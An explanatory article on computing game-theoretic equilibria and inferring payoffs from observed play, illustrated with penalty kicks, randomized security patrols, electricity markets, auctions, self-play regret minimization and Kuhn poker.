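# Computing the equilibria of games, and inferring a game from how it is played

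## Games, equilibria and the two problems

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A firm setting a price, a driver picking a route and a goalkeeper facing a penalty all need some idea of what others will do before they can choose the best action. The theory's main tool is the equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

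That idea leads to two computational problems. The first is to compute how participants will play, given what they want. The second, which researchers call inverse game theory, is to infer what participants want from observations of their play.

### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a number for each player at every combination of actions. This number, called the player's payoff or utility, measures how good the outcome is for that player. It need not be money. A driver who hates left turns has a payoff that falls with every left turn, and someone who enjoys a rival's failure has a payoff that rises with it. Goldberg (2011) points out in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that adding a constant to all the payoffs doesn't change the equilibria. Multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't either, so theorists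 can rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

In a simplified penalty kick in football, the kicker shoots left or right. The keeper, who cannot wait to see where the ball goes, dives left or right at the same moment. "Left" means the same side of the goal for both players. The chance of a goal depends on both choices, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
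|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Kicker shoots right | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The kicker's payoff is the probability of a goal, and the keeper's is the probability of no goal. This kicker's chance of scoring is 0.1 higher on the right than on the left, whether or not the keeper guesses the correct side.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both players go left, the kicker does better by switching to right (1.0 instead of 0.6). If the kicker goes right and the keeper left, the keeper does better by switching to right. If both go right, the kicker does better by switching to left, and then so does the keeper, which returns them to the start. So the players have to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, for example "left with probability 0.4, right with probability 0.6". When players mix, each cares about their expected payoff, the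 average over the random choices. A best response is a strategy, mixed or not, that gives a player the highest expected payoff given what the others do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent mixed strategies, one per player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. The name honours the mathematician John Nash, and Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that the players act without communicating or forming coalitions. (Where they can coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light, the fitting notion is the wider one of correlated equilibrium.)

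### Solving the penalty kick

Nash also gave the test that makes small games solvable by hand. A set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is one of that player's best actions. A player would drop the worse of two actions, so a player who mixes between them must earn the same from both.

Let the keeper dive left with probability q. The kicker's chances of scoring are then

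- shooting left: 0.6q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.3q
- shooting right: 1.0q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 + 0.3q

and these are equal when q = 1/3. Now let the kicker shoot left with probability p. The keeper concedes a goal with probability

- diving left: 0.6p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.4p
- diving right: 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p

and these are equal when p = 1/2. In the only equilibrium of this game the kicker goes left half the time, the keeper goes left a third of the time, and the kicker scores with probability 0.8.

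Oddly, each player's payoffs determined the other player's probabilities. The kicker is stronger on the right but still shoots to both sides equally often. That strength instead leads the keeper to dive to that side two times out of three.

When the keeper dives left one third of the time, the kicker earns 0.8 from either side and so has no reason to prefer a half-and-half mix based on these payoffs alone. The keeper's reply to any other mix keeps the kicker at half and half. If the kicker went left 60% of the time, the keeper would always dive left, and the scoring probability would drop to 0.76.

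Professionals seem to play this way. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, tested two implications of equilibrium on penalty kicks from professional matches. Players' success rates were statistically identical across their choices, as the indifference condition requires, and their choices were serially independent, so earlier kicks did not help predict the next one. Palacios-Huerta reports that the tests had substantial power to distinguish equilibrium play from the alternatives, which matters because a test with too little data can miss real differences. Amateurs may play this way too. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, had junior players face the same opponents repeatedly, which allowed the analysis to account for differences between pairs of players, and found results consistent with a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

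### Regret and near-equilibrium

Real play, and most computed play, deviates slightly from equilibrium, and regret measures by how much. A player's regret at a given set of strategies is the most that player could gain by switching strategies while the other players kept theirs.

Suppose the keeper dives left half the time instead of one third, while the kicker still shoots left half the time. The kicker now scores 0.75 on the left and 0.85 on the right, or 0.8 on average, and could gain 0.05 by always shooting right. This possible gain is the kicker's regret. The keeper concedes 0.8 whichever way they dive, so has no regret. The larger regret is 0.05, so the pair of strategies is a 0.05-approximate Nash equilibrium. In general, an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to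 1. An exact equilibrium has ε = 0.

A small ε means that each player could gain little by changing strategy, not that they play almost as they would in equilibrium. If the kicker shoots left half the time, any keeper who dives left between one sixth and one half of the time satisfies the definition with ε = 0.05. Goldberg uses a stricter definition, under which every action a player sometimes uses must earn within ε of the best available. The kicker above sometimes shoots left, which earns 0.1 less than shooting right, so the same pair of strategies meets the stricter definition only if ε is at least 0.1.

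### Zero-sum and general-sum games

The penalty kick is a zero-sum game because whatever the kicker gains, the keeper loses. (The two payoffs as written add up to 1, but subtracting one half from each makes them add up to zero and changes nothing else.) Chess and two-player poker are also zero-sum. Most of economic and social life is not, because people can gain or lose together. Games without the zero-sum restriction are called general-sum games.

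Goldberg's example of a general-sum game is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and each gets 8 if both choose the stag. A hunter who chooses the stag alone gets 0, and one who chooses the hare gets 1 whatever the other does. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt the stag, both hunt the hare, or each hunts the stag with probability 1/8. In the third, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 8 × 1/8 = 1, the same as the hare. Each hunter's expected payoff is therefore 8 in the stag equilibrium and 1 in the other two. Equilibrium analysis alone does not determine which of the three will occur.

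Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, observed that each player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and that this need not hold for games in general. Finding one equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is therefore enough to determine each player's expected payoff in all of them.

### Nash's theorem

The 1950 paper proves that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their actions. The theorem covers the stag hunt, poker with any number of players, and any auction with a fixed list of possible bids.

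Nash's first proof relied on a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani. The proof in the 1951 paper is easier to follow because it sets up an explicit procedure for adjusting strategies. The procedure starts from any set of mixed strategies. For each player and each action, it computes how much the player would gain by switching to that action outright, counting a loss as zero. It then adds each gain to the probability of its action and divides by the new total, so that the player's probabilities again sum to 1. The new strategies shift probability towards actions that would have given a higher payoff.

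If the starting point is an equilibrium, every gain is zero and the adjustment changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the adjustment changes nothing. Each player uses some action that does no better than that player's average, so the gain on that action is zero. If any of that player's other actions had a positive gain, the division would shrink the probability of the zero-gain action, contradicting the assumption. All the gains are therefore zero, and the strategies are an equilibrium. So the equilibria of the game are exactly the fixed points of the adjustment. Brouwer's theorem, a standard result of topology, guarantees that a continuous map from a space of this shape to itself has at least one fixed point, so the game has an equilibrium.

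Nash's proof does not give a fast way to find an equilibrium, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists without showing how to find it. Repeating Nash's adjustment until it settles fails even for the penalty kick. If the two players start close to their equilibrium mixes, but not exactly on them, repeated adjustment moves the pair around the equilibrium in a slowly widening spiral.

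Other methods compute equilibria quickly in two-player zero-sum games. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) contrasts these games with general games, for which nobody had found an efficient method that always works.

The exact probabilities in an equilibrium sometimes cannot be written as fractions. Nash analyzed a simplified three-player poker game with a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. This number is irrational, so a computer that outputs fractions can only approximate it. This is one reason computer scientists care about ε-approximate equilibria.

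### Payoffs in, play out, and the reverse

The forward problem is to find an equilibrium given the payoffs. In the penalty kick above, the payoffs are four scoring probabilities, and in equilibrium the kicker goes left half the time and the keeper dives left a third of the time. The inverse problem is to find payoffs that make observed play an equilibrium, as when an analyst sees the kicker and keeper play with these frequencies but does not know the scoring probabilities. Finding such payoffs is called rationalising the play, and more than one set of payoffs can rationalise the same play.

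*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) describes both problems. Classical analysis assumes known payoffs and predicts a stable state, while the inverse problem starts from observed joint actions and looks for payoffs that make them consistent with an equilibrium. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) study a version of the inverse problem in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. Two players repeat their mixed strategies, and the observer sees only the resulting pair of actions in each round and must estimate the strategies' probabilities by counting.

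Both problems can be stated in terms of regret. In the forward problem, the analyst knows the payoffs and looks for strategies that leave no player with regret, while in the inverse problem the strategies are the data and the analyst looks for payoffs under which no player regrets them. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) add up what all the players could gain by deviating from the observed behaviour and look for payoffs that make the total small.

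The inverse problem matters because an analyst usually sees what people do but not what they want. Penalty kicks are an exception, since everyone knows that the kicker wants a goal and the keeper does not, and match records give the scoring rates. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) use the more typical example of drivers who share a road network. An observer can measure the travel time, distance and number of intersections on each route, but cannot directly measure how much a driver minds an extra intersection compared with an extra minute.

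Extrapolating from past behaviour without knowing the payoffs works as long as nothing changes. When something does change, extrapolation can even get the direction wrong, as the penalty kick shows. Suppose that the kicker picks up an injury, so that a shot to the right with the keeper going left now scores with probability 0.8 instead of 1.0, and the other three numbers stay the same. Solving the new game by the same two indifference conditions shows that the kicker now shoots right three times out of four, up from one in two, although common sense suggests that the injury would make those shots less frequent. The keeper dives left half the time instead of a third, because leaving the right side open is now less risky, and the kicker scores with probability 0.75. Even an accurate record of a thousand earlier kicks would not have revealed this without the payoffs. Economists call a forecast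 of play under conditions that nobody has yet observed a counterfactual prediction.

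## What people compute equilibria for

In the penalty kick above, a keeper who plays the equilibrium strategy concedes a goal with probability 0.8 whatever the kicker does, even if the kicker knows the strategy. Some people compute equilibria to find strategies with this kind of guarantee. Others want to predict how self-interested firms will act, test new rules before they take effect, or set a target for training software agents.

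### Patrols that an attacker can watch

An airport police force cannot guard every road and terminal at once, and an attacker can watch for weeks before choosing where to strike. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower learns its probabilities (though not each day's random draw) and then chooses a best response. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the commitment that gives the leader the highest payoff, given how the follower will respond, and that response. If two responses are equally good for the follower, by convention the follower picks the one the leader prefers. The leader can usually bring this about by changing the probabilities very slightly.

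Being able to commit can substantially raise the leader's payoff. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) illustrate this with a standard example in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader: down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays up because it gives a higher payoff against either reply, so the follower plays left and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to down, the follower's best reply is right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing up and down with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between left and right, and the leader's expected payoff is 2.5, assuming the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor.

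Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best mixed strategy for a leader to commit to in a two-player game. For each of the follower's actions, their method looks for the mixed strategy that earns the leader the most, considering only strategies to which that action is a best response. Each search is a linear program, which means it maximises a weighted sum of unknowns (here the leader's probabilities) subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Computers solve such problems quickly. Some of the programs may have no solution, but at least one does, and the leader uses the best strategy found.

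Suppose that one police unit can guard either a terminal or a car park, and that the payoffs are as follows.

| Target | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Police, unguarded | Police, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 8 | −2 | −9 | 0 |
| Car park | 3 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Let the unit guard the terminal with probability c, and the car park otherwise. The attacker expects

- from the terminal: 8(1 − c) − 2c = 8 − 10c
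- from the car park: 3c − 2(1 − c) = 5c − 2

and these are equal when c = 2/3. The first program assumes an attack on the terminal, which requires c to be at most 2/3. The police lose 9(1 − c) on average, so they set c = 2/3 and lose 3. The second assumes an attack on the car park, which requires c to be at least 2/3. The loss is now 3c, so c = 2/3 is again best, and they lose 2. The second answer wins: guard the terminal two thirds of the time, or a hair more to tip the attacker towards the car park. Guarding the terminal every day would cost 3 on average, and tossing a coin would cost 4.5.

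### From the airport to the game reserve

The Los Angeles airport police began using this idea in August 2007. Their program, ARMOR, draws random schedules for road checkpoints and, since that November, for dog patrols in the terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) bases the payoffs on the chance of catching an attacker, the damage an attack would do and the type of attacker, from petty criminals to well-financed terrorists. In the largest dog-patrol game, the police could choose among 784 allocations and the attacker among eight terminals.

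Solving that game with one type of attacker takes eight linear programs. With four types, the basic method treats every combination of their choices as a separate action, which requires 8⁴ = 4,096 programs. Pita and colleagues instead solved a single larger problem that includes some yes-or-no variables. Their method took under 80 seconds with four types, while the basic method could not solve the game with more than two types in 20 minutes.

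ARMOR's developers calculated that three dog teams scheduled by the system protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. That result depends on the payoffs in their model. The field evidence was informal. Police told the developers that they had previously just alternated checkpoints, and officers at ARMOR's checkpoints made several arrests, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport. Attacks are too rare to measure ARMOR's effect by counting them. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the police kept using ARMOR for ten years. Milind Tambe co-wrote that overview and the airport, Coast Guard and Metro studies, so most of this evidence comes from the group that built the systems.

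The US Coast Guard has scheduled patrols in the port of Boston with a similar program, PROTECT, since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) bases its payoffs on values that risk analysts assigned to the port's targets. It also drops the assumption that attackers always choose the best target, and models attackers who choose better targets more often. Before the program was introduced, patrols dipped on one day of the week and peaked on another, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. Afterwards the dip disappeared and valuable areas had steady coverage. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported more illicit activity even though no boats had been added. But the same team had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the program.

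Users sometimes found the randomness suspicious. One complained that no patrol in a 60-day test had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. But if 60 start times are chosen at random from the 24 hours of the day, nearly two hours go unused on average.

Fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro is common enough to measure. Perrault and colleagues recount that officers could not follow the first game-theoretic schedules because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting them, so the researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions. Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Security Games in the Field*, then compared the new schedules with uniformly random ones over 21 weekdays on a line of 22 stations. Two officers followed the new schedules on 11 days and the random ones on the other ten, when they could adjust the schedule using what they knew of the situation. The game-theoretic schedules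 averaged 15.52 captures per 30 minutes and the random ones 9.55, a statistically significant difference. Some of the gain may come simply from sending officers to busier places, since a uniform schedule ignores how busy each place is.

Wildlife rangers have far more data and far more ground to cover. At one point 60 rangers patrolled almost 4,000 square kilometres of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, divides a park into one-kilometre squares and treats each as the territory of a poacher who may or may not set snares. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) presents a version that uses a statistical model of poaching instead of assuming that poachers choose best responses. The model learns from patrol records how likely rangers are to find snares in a square at each level of patrolling, and the planner picks the routes that do best against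 that model.

In the field tests, rangers did not know which areas the model rated as risky. In Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, in the winter of 2018–19, they found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares, 5 of 40 medium-risk ones and none of 36 low-risk ones. An earlier, smaller trial at Murchison Falls gave less clear results. Rangers found more per square in high-risk squares, but they also walked much further there, and they found less per kilometre (6 finds in 72 kilometres) than in low-risk squares (2 in 13). The trials tested the forecast of where the snares are, but did not compare the game's routes with routes that rangers would have planned themselves.

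PROTECT spread to New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that PAWS had become part of SMART, the software in which many rangers log their patrols. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) describes pilots of a newer prediction model in Uganda and Nigeria, with risk ratings again hidden from rangers. According to Pickles's *Catching needles in haystacks* (2026), patrol-planning methods that have been both used and assessed are still rare. It describes one from Malaysia that uses search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, instead of a game. Rangers there went from detecting 16% of active poaching incursions to 50%, with the same number of teams. This is a before-and-after comparison, like Boston's, but it suggests that much of the benefit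 of better patrols may not require an equilibrium.

### Forecasting what firms will do

The police need a good strategy for one side only, but a regulator worried about electricity prices needs to know what all the generating companies will do. Equilibrium models suit electricity markets because analysts know roughly what each power plant costs to run.

Suppose two companies can each generate power at 30 euros per unit, and the market price is 120 minus their total output. Each chooses its most profitable output given the other's. In equilibrium each produces 30 units and the price is 60, twice the cost. Now suppose each has already promised 30 units to households at a fixed price. The companies earn nothing extra on those units when the market price rises, so they gain less by holding back output. Each now produces 40 units and the price falls to 40.

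James Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia applied this reasoning to three American power markets in their 2008 article *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*. Companies in these markets bid whole schedules of prices and quantities, so many equilibria can exist. The three economists therefore computed a range of prices, from the price if nobody held back output to the price if companies competed as in the example above. The simulated prices were far above the real ones when the simulations left out the companies' commitments to retail customers, and including those commitments made the forecasts accurate.

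A forecast like this also assumes that people play an equilibrium, and laboratory subjects often don't. Penalty kicks are a good place to check because their payoffs are known. In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (2002), Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 kicks from the French and Italian top leagues. They allowed for differences between kickers and could not reject the hypothesis that each player's options were equally successful. They had few kicks per player, though, so their tests could have missed modest departures from equilibrium.

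Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 penalty kicks, including at least 30 for each of 22 kickers and 20 keepers. In the equilibrium computed from the pooled scoring rates, kickers shoot to their stronger side 61.5% of the time and keepers dive there 58.0% of the time. The actual figures were 60.0% and 57.7%. This is unusually close for a forecast of human behaviour, but the players were experienced professionals with a lot at stake, and the game is simple and has a single equilibrium. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people behave in an unfamiliar market.

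### Trying out rules before adopting them

Computing an equilibrium can predict how people will bid in an auction format that does not exist yet, where bids from the old format can mislead. Suppose two bidders each independently value an item at between 0 and 100 euros, with every amount equally likely. If the winner pays the losing bid, each does best to bid their true value, and the seller earns 33 euros on average. If the seller switched to making the winner pay their own bid and assumed the bids would stay the same, they would expect 67 euros. But in the new equilibrium each bidder bids only half their value, and the seller still earns 33 euros on average.

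Real formats are too complicated for this kind of algebra, so researchers compute the equilibria. In *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions* (2017), David Thompson and Kevin Leyton-Brown did this for the auctions in which search engines sell advertising space. They generated many random auctions and computed the Nash equilibria under three formats. The format that search engines had already settled on, in which advertisers pay according to the next-highest bid and bids count for more if users are more likely to click, consistently showed the best advertisements. No format was as clearly best for revenue, which depended heavily on which equilibrium the advertisers reached. A seller who cares mainly about revenue therefore can't choose a format from the equilibria alone.

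### Agents that meet strangers

A designer who doesn't know which opponents a software agent will face may train it toward an equilibrium strategy because that seems safe. *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager, 2007) disputes this, because an equilibrium is little help to an agent whose opponents are doing something else. Researchers had often judged a learning algorithm by whether copies of it settled into an equilibrium when they played each other, and the paper questions why that should matter. It argues for specifying the kinds of opponent an agent will meet and then looking for the agent that gets the highest payoff against them.

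The criticism is weakest in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against every opponent. Programs for poker rely on this guarantee. But playing the equilibrium can mean failing to exploit an opponent's mistakes. If a penalty kicker shoots to one side too often, a goalkeeper could gain by always diving to that side, but gains nothing by playing the equilibrium strategy.

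In general-sum games there may be no guarantee at all. An agent that has learned to hunt the stag with copies of itself gets nothing when its partner hunts hares, although both are playing equilibrium strategies. Something like this happened in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent by repeatedly computing approximate equilibria, without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game its play did not fit with that of agents trained on human games, which the researchers took as evidence of multiple equilibria. In 2022 Bakhtin and another team reported agents that also had to stay close to human play. Two of them ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. This supports Shoham, Powers and Grenager's advice, since human play provided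 information about the opponents.

### Where the payoffs come from

All of these calculations start from the players' payoffs. Diplomacy's rules specify them, and cost records provide much of the information for power plants. An attacker's or poacher's payoffs have to be estimated. The Los Angeles police used their own expert judgement, and the Coast Guard hired risk analysts. Researchers without access to such experts use substitutes. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) tests patrol-planning methods using elephant counts from Etosha National Park in Namibia and passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations as target values. Elephant counts are a reasonable guide to where poachers want to go, but they leave out the risk and effort of getting there.

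A wrong estimate of the attacker's payoffs can erase the benefit of computing the equilibrium. Suppose the attacker in the two-target example gains 13 from an unguarded terminal, but the police believe the figure is 8. They guard the terminal just over two thirds of the time, expecting an attack on the car park and an average loss of 2. The attacker goes to the terminal instead, and the police lose 3, as much as if they had guarded the terminal every day. With the right number, they would have guarded it three quarters of the time and lost 2.25.

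## Two-player zero-sum games: linear programming and self-play

In most games, a player can't choose well without guessing what the opponent will do, and the opponent is guessing too. Two-player zero-sum games are easier because each player can instead choose the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. When both do so, their strategies form an equilibrium.

### One linear program for each player

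Suppose the penalty kicker has to announce the probability p of shooting left before the kick. The keeper will dive whichever way concedes less, so the kicker scores with probability 1 − 0.4p or 0.7 + 0.2p, whichever is smaller. The best announcement solves a linear program: maximise v subject to

- 1 − 0.4p ≥ v (the keeper dives left)
- 0.7 + 0.2p ≥ v (the keeper dives right)
- 0 ≤ p ≤ 1

One expression falls as p grows and the other rises, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/2 and v = 0.8. If instead the keeper has to announce the probability q of diving left, they minimise w subject to 0.9 − 0.3q ≤ w and 0.7 + 0.3q ≤ w, which gives q = 1/3 and w = 0.8.

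Both programs give 0.8, so having to announce first costs neither player anything. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If u(x, y) is one player's expected payoff when that player uses the mixed strategy x and the opponent uses y, then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

Game theorists call this common number the value of the game.

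In the kick game, adding one third of the first constraint to two thirds of the second cancels p and leaves v ≤ 0.8, so the kicker can't guarantee more than 0.8. These weights are the keeper's equilibrium probabilities. This is an example of duality. Every linear program has a partner, and if either has an optimal solution, the two optimal values are equal. The keeper's program is the partner of the kicker's. *The Minimax Theorem* (Daskalakis, 2017) uses duality to prove the theorem, and also proves that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. This can fail in general-sum games such as the stag hunt.

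In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed how to solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, which proved that these games are tractable. The programs can still be enormous, because they have a variable for each of one player's actions and a constraint for each of the other's.

### Regret over many rounds

For bigger games, researchers mostly let two copies of a learning program play each other, a method called self-play. The programs try to keep regret low over time. After T rounds, a player's average regret is

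(1/T) × (what the best single action would have earned over all T rounds − what the player actually earned),

with the opponent's play held fixed.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's regret matching, published in 2000, is one of the simplest ways to keep regret low. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the player's actual strategy. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, or among all actions with equal probability if no total is positive. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. A player who loses with rock against paper has a regret of 1 for paper, which would have drawn, and 2 for scissors, which would have won, and so next plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with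 probability 2/3.

The table shows eight rounds of the penalty kick, with both players starting from an even mix. The regrets use expected payoffs, and each cell gives the totals for left and then right at the end of the round.

| Round | Kicker's chance of left | Keeper's chance of left | Kicker's total regrets | Keeper's total regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05, 0.05 | 0, 0 |
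| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15, 0.05 | −0.15, 0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | −0.45, 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15, −0.05 | −0.45, 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.15, −0.25 | −0.15, 0.15 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.15, −0.45 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15, −0.35 | 0.30, 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.30, −0.30 |

In round 1, for example, the kicker would have gained 0.05 by always shooting right and lost 0.05 by always shooting left, so in round 2 the kicker always shoots right.

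By round 8 both players are going left every time, which is far from equilibrium. But over the eight rounds the kicker went left with an average probability of 0.625 and the keeper with 0.3125, compared with equilibrium values of 0.5 and 0.333. The best reply to this average keeper scores 0.80625, and the best reply to this average kicker holds the score to 0.75. The gap between these scores, 0.05625, is exactly the sum of the two players' average regrets, 0.15/8 and 0.30/8.

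That link between regret and equilibrium holds in every two-player zero-sum game. Suppose both players' average regret is at most ε, and let m be the kicker's average score over the rounds.

1. Payoffs are linear in the keeper's probabilities, so an action's average score against the keeper's sequence of strategies equals its score against the keeper's average strategy. The kicker's regret is at most ε, so nothing scores more than m + ε against that average.
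2. By the same reasoning, nothing the keeper does holds the kicker's average strategy below m − ε.
3. When the two average strategies meet, the score therefore lies between m − ε and m + ε. Neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating, so the pair is a 2ε-approximate equilibrium.

The proof needs a single number m for both players' results, which works only because one player's gain is the other's loss. In general-sum games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

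*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, gives a bound that, in a one-shot game, keeps the average regret of regret matching below Δ√n/√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs and n the number of actions. This guarantees that the kicker's average regret is below 0.01 after 3,200 rounds. The bound is pessimistic, since after eight rounds it allows 0.2, while the kicker's actual regret was below 0.02. The lecture notes *AI, Games, and Markets* describe tests on random games with at least 100 actions per player. When the two players updated in turn instead of simultaneously, regret matching did about as well as a method with a much better theoretical convergence rate.

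### Why the current strategies cycle

In the table, the kicker goes right, the keeper follows, the kicker switches to left, and the keeper eventually follows again. Each player reacts to the other's recent choices.

Cycling in self-play need not die out. Let x be the kicker's probability of going left minus 1/2, and y the keeper's minus 1/3. The kicker's chance of scoring is then 0.8 − 0.6xy. Suppose both players use a simpler rule than regret matching, shifting their probabilities each round toward the better option by an amount proportional to its advantage. With step size s, the pair (x, y) becomes (x − sy, y + sx), and the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + s². With s = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 rounds, until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

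One fix is for each player to work out where both would be after an ordinary step, then go back and take the real step using the payoffs at that point. This replaces the growth factor with 1 − s² + s⁴, which is less than 1 for any s between 0 and 1. With s = 0.1, the distance halves about every 140 rounds. Optimistic methods get a similar effect with less computation by using the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. Regularised methods add a penalty for moving away from some reference strategy, such as choosing at random, which pulls the spiral inwards. The penalty also changes the game, so the learner ends up at a slightly wrong equilibrium unless the penalty shrinks or the reference strategy moves over time.

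This matters in practice because keeping the average means storing a second copy of the strategy. Averaging is harder when the strategy is a neural network, since averaging the parameters of many networks does not in general produce their average strategy. The current strategies of standard regret matching can fail to converge even in tiny games. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, study a variant that looks ahead and divides the regrets by their overall size. They prove that its current strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game given as a payoff table. If the equilibrium is unique, the error near it shrinks by a constant factor each round, provided the step size ends up small enough. They could compute where the process settled in 184 of their 216 random games, and the step size met this condition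 in all 184.

### Games with hidden cards

Poker players act in turn, and each sees cards that their opponents can't. Game theorists describe such a game in extensive form, as a tree that branches at every decision and every deal of the cards, with payoffs at the ends. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player to move can't tell apart, usually because they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. The player must choose each action with the same probability at all of these points.

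Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game invented by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, has three cards numbered 1 to 3. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. They take turns to pass or bet one more chip, starting with player 1.

| Play | Result |
|---|---|
| pass, pass | higher card wins 1 |
| pass, bet, pass | player 2 wins 1 |
| pass, bet, bet | higher card wins 2 |
| bet, pass | player 1 wins 1 |
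| bet, bet | higher card wins 2 |

Passing after a bet is folding, and betting after a bet is calling. Each player has six information sets. Player 1 has one for each of the three cards at the start and one for each card after "pass, bet". Player 2 has one for each card after a pass and one for each card after a bet.

Listing every complete plan would turn this into a payoff table, but six information sets with two actions each already give each player 2⁶ = 64 plans, and the number doubles with every further set. The sequence form avoids this by recording, for each sequence of a player's own actions with a given card, the probability that the player makes all of those choices. Holding the 1, for instance, player 1 has weights for "bet" and "pass" that sum to 1, and weights for "pass, then fold" and "pass, then call" that sum to the weight of "pass". Each player has 13 weights in total, including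 one for having done nothing yet. The constraints are linear, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's weights, so the same kind of linear program as the kicker's works here. Its size grows with the tree, not with the number of plans.

*A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* recounts that the first poker programs used standard linear programming software on simplified games. The full game of two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, far too many for that software.

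### Counterfactual regret minimisation by hand

In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set. Each iteration does the following at each one.

1. Compute the probability that the cards and the opponent would bring play there if the player tried to get there. This leaves out the player's own earlier choices, hence "counterfactual".
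2. For each action, compute the expected payoff of taking it now and following the current strategies afterwards.
3. Subtract the expected payoff of the current strategy, multiply by the probability from step 1, and add the result to that action's running total.
4. Set the next strategy by regret matching on the totals.

Suppose player 1 starts a hand with the 1, the worst card, and both players initially choose at random. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds half the time and calls half the time, so player 1 loses 0.5 chips on average. If player 1 passes, player 2 passes half the time, and player 1 loses 1 chip. Otherwise player 2 bets, and player 1 folds or calls at random and loses 1.5 on average. Passing is therefore worth −1.25 and the even mix −0.875, so betting is 0.375 better than the mix and passing is 0.375 worse. Multiplying these differences by 1/3, the chance of getting the 1, brings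 the total for betting to 1/8 and the total for passing to −1/8.

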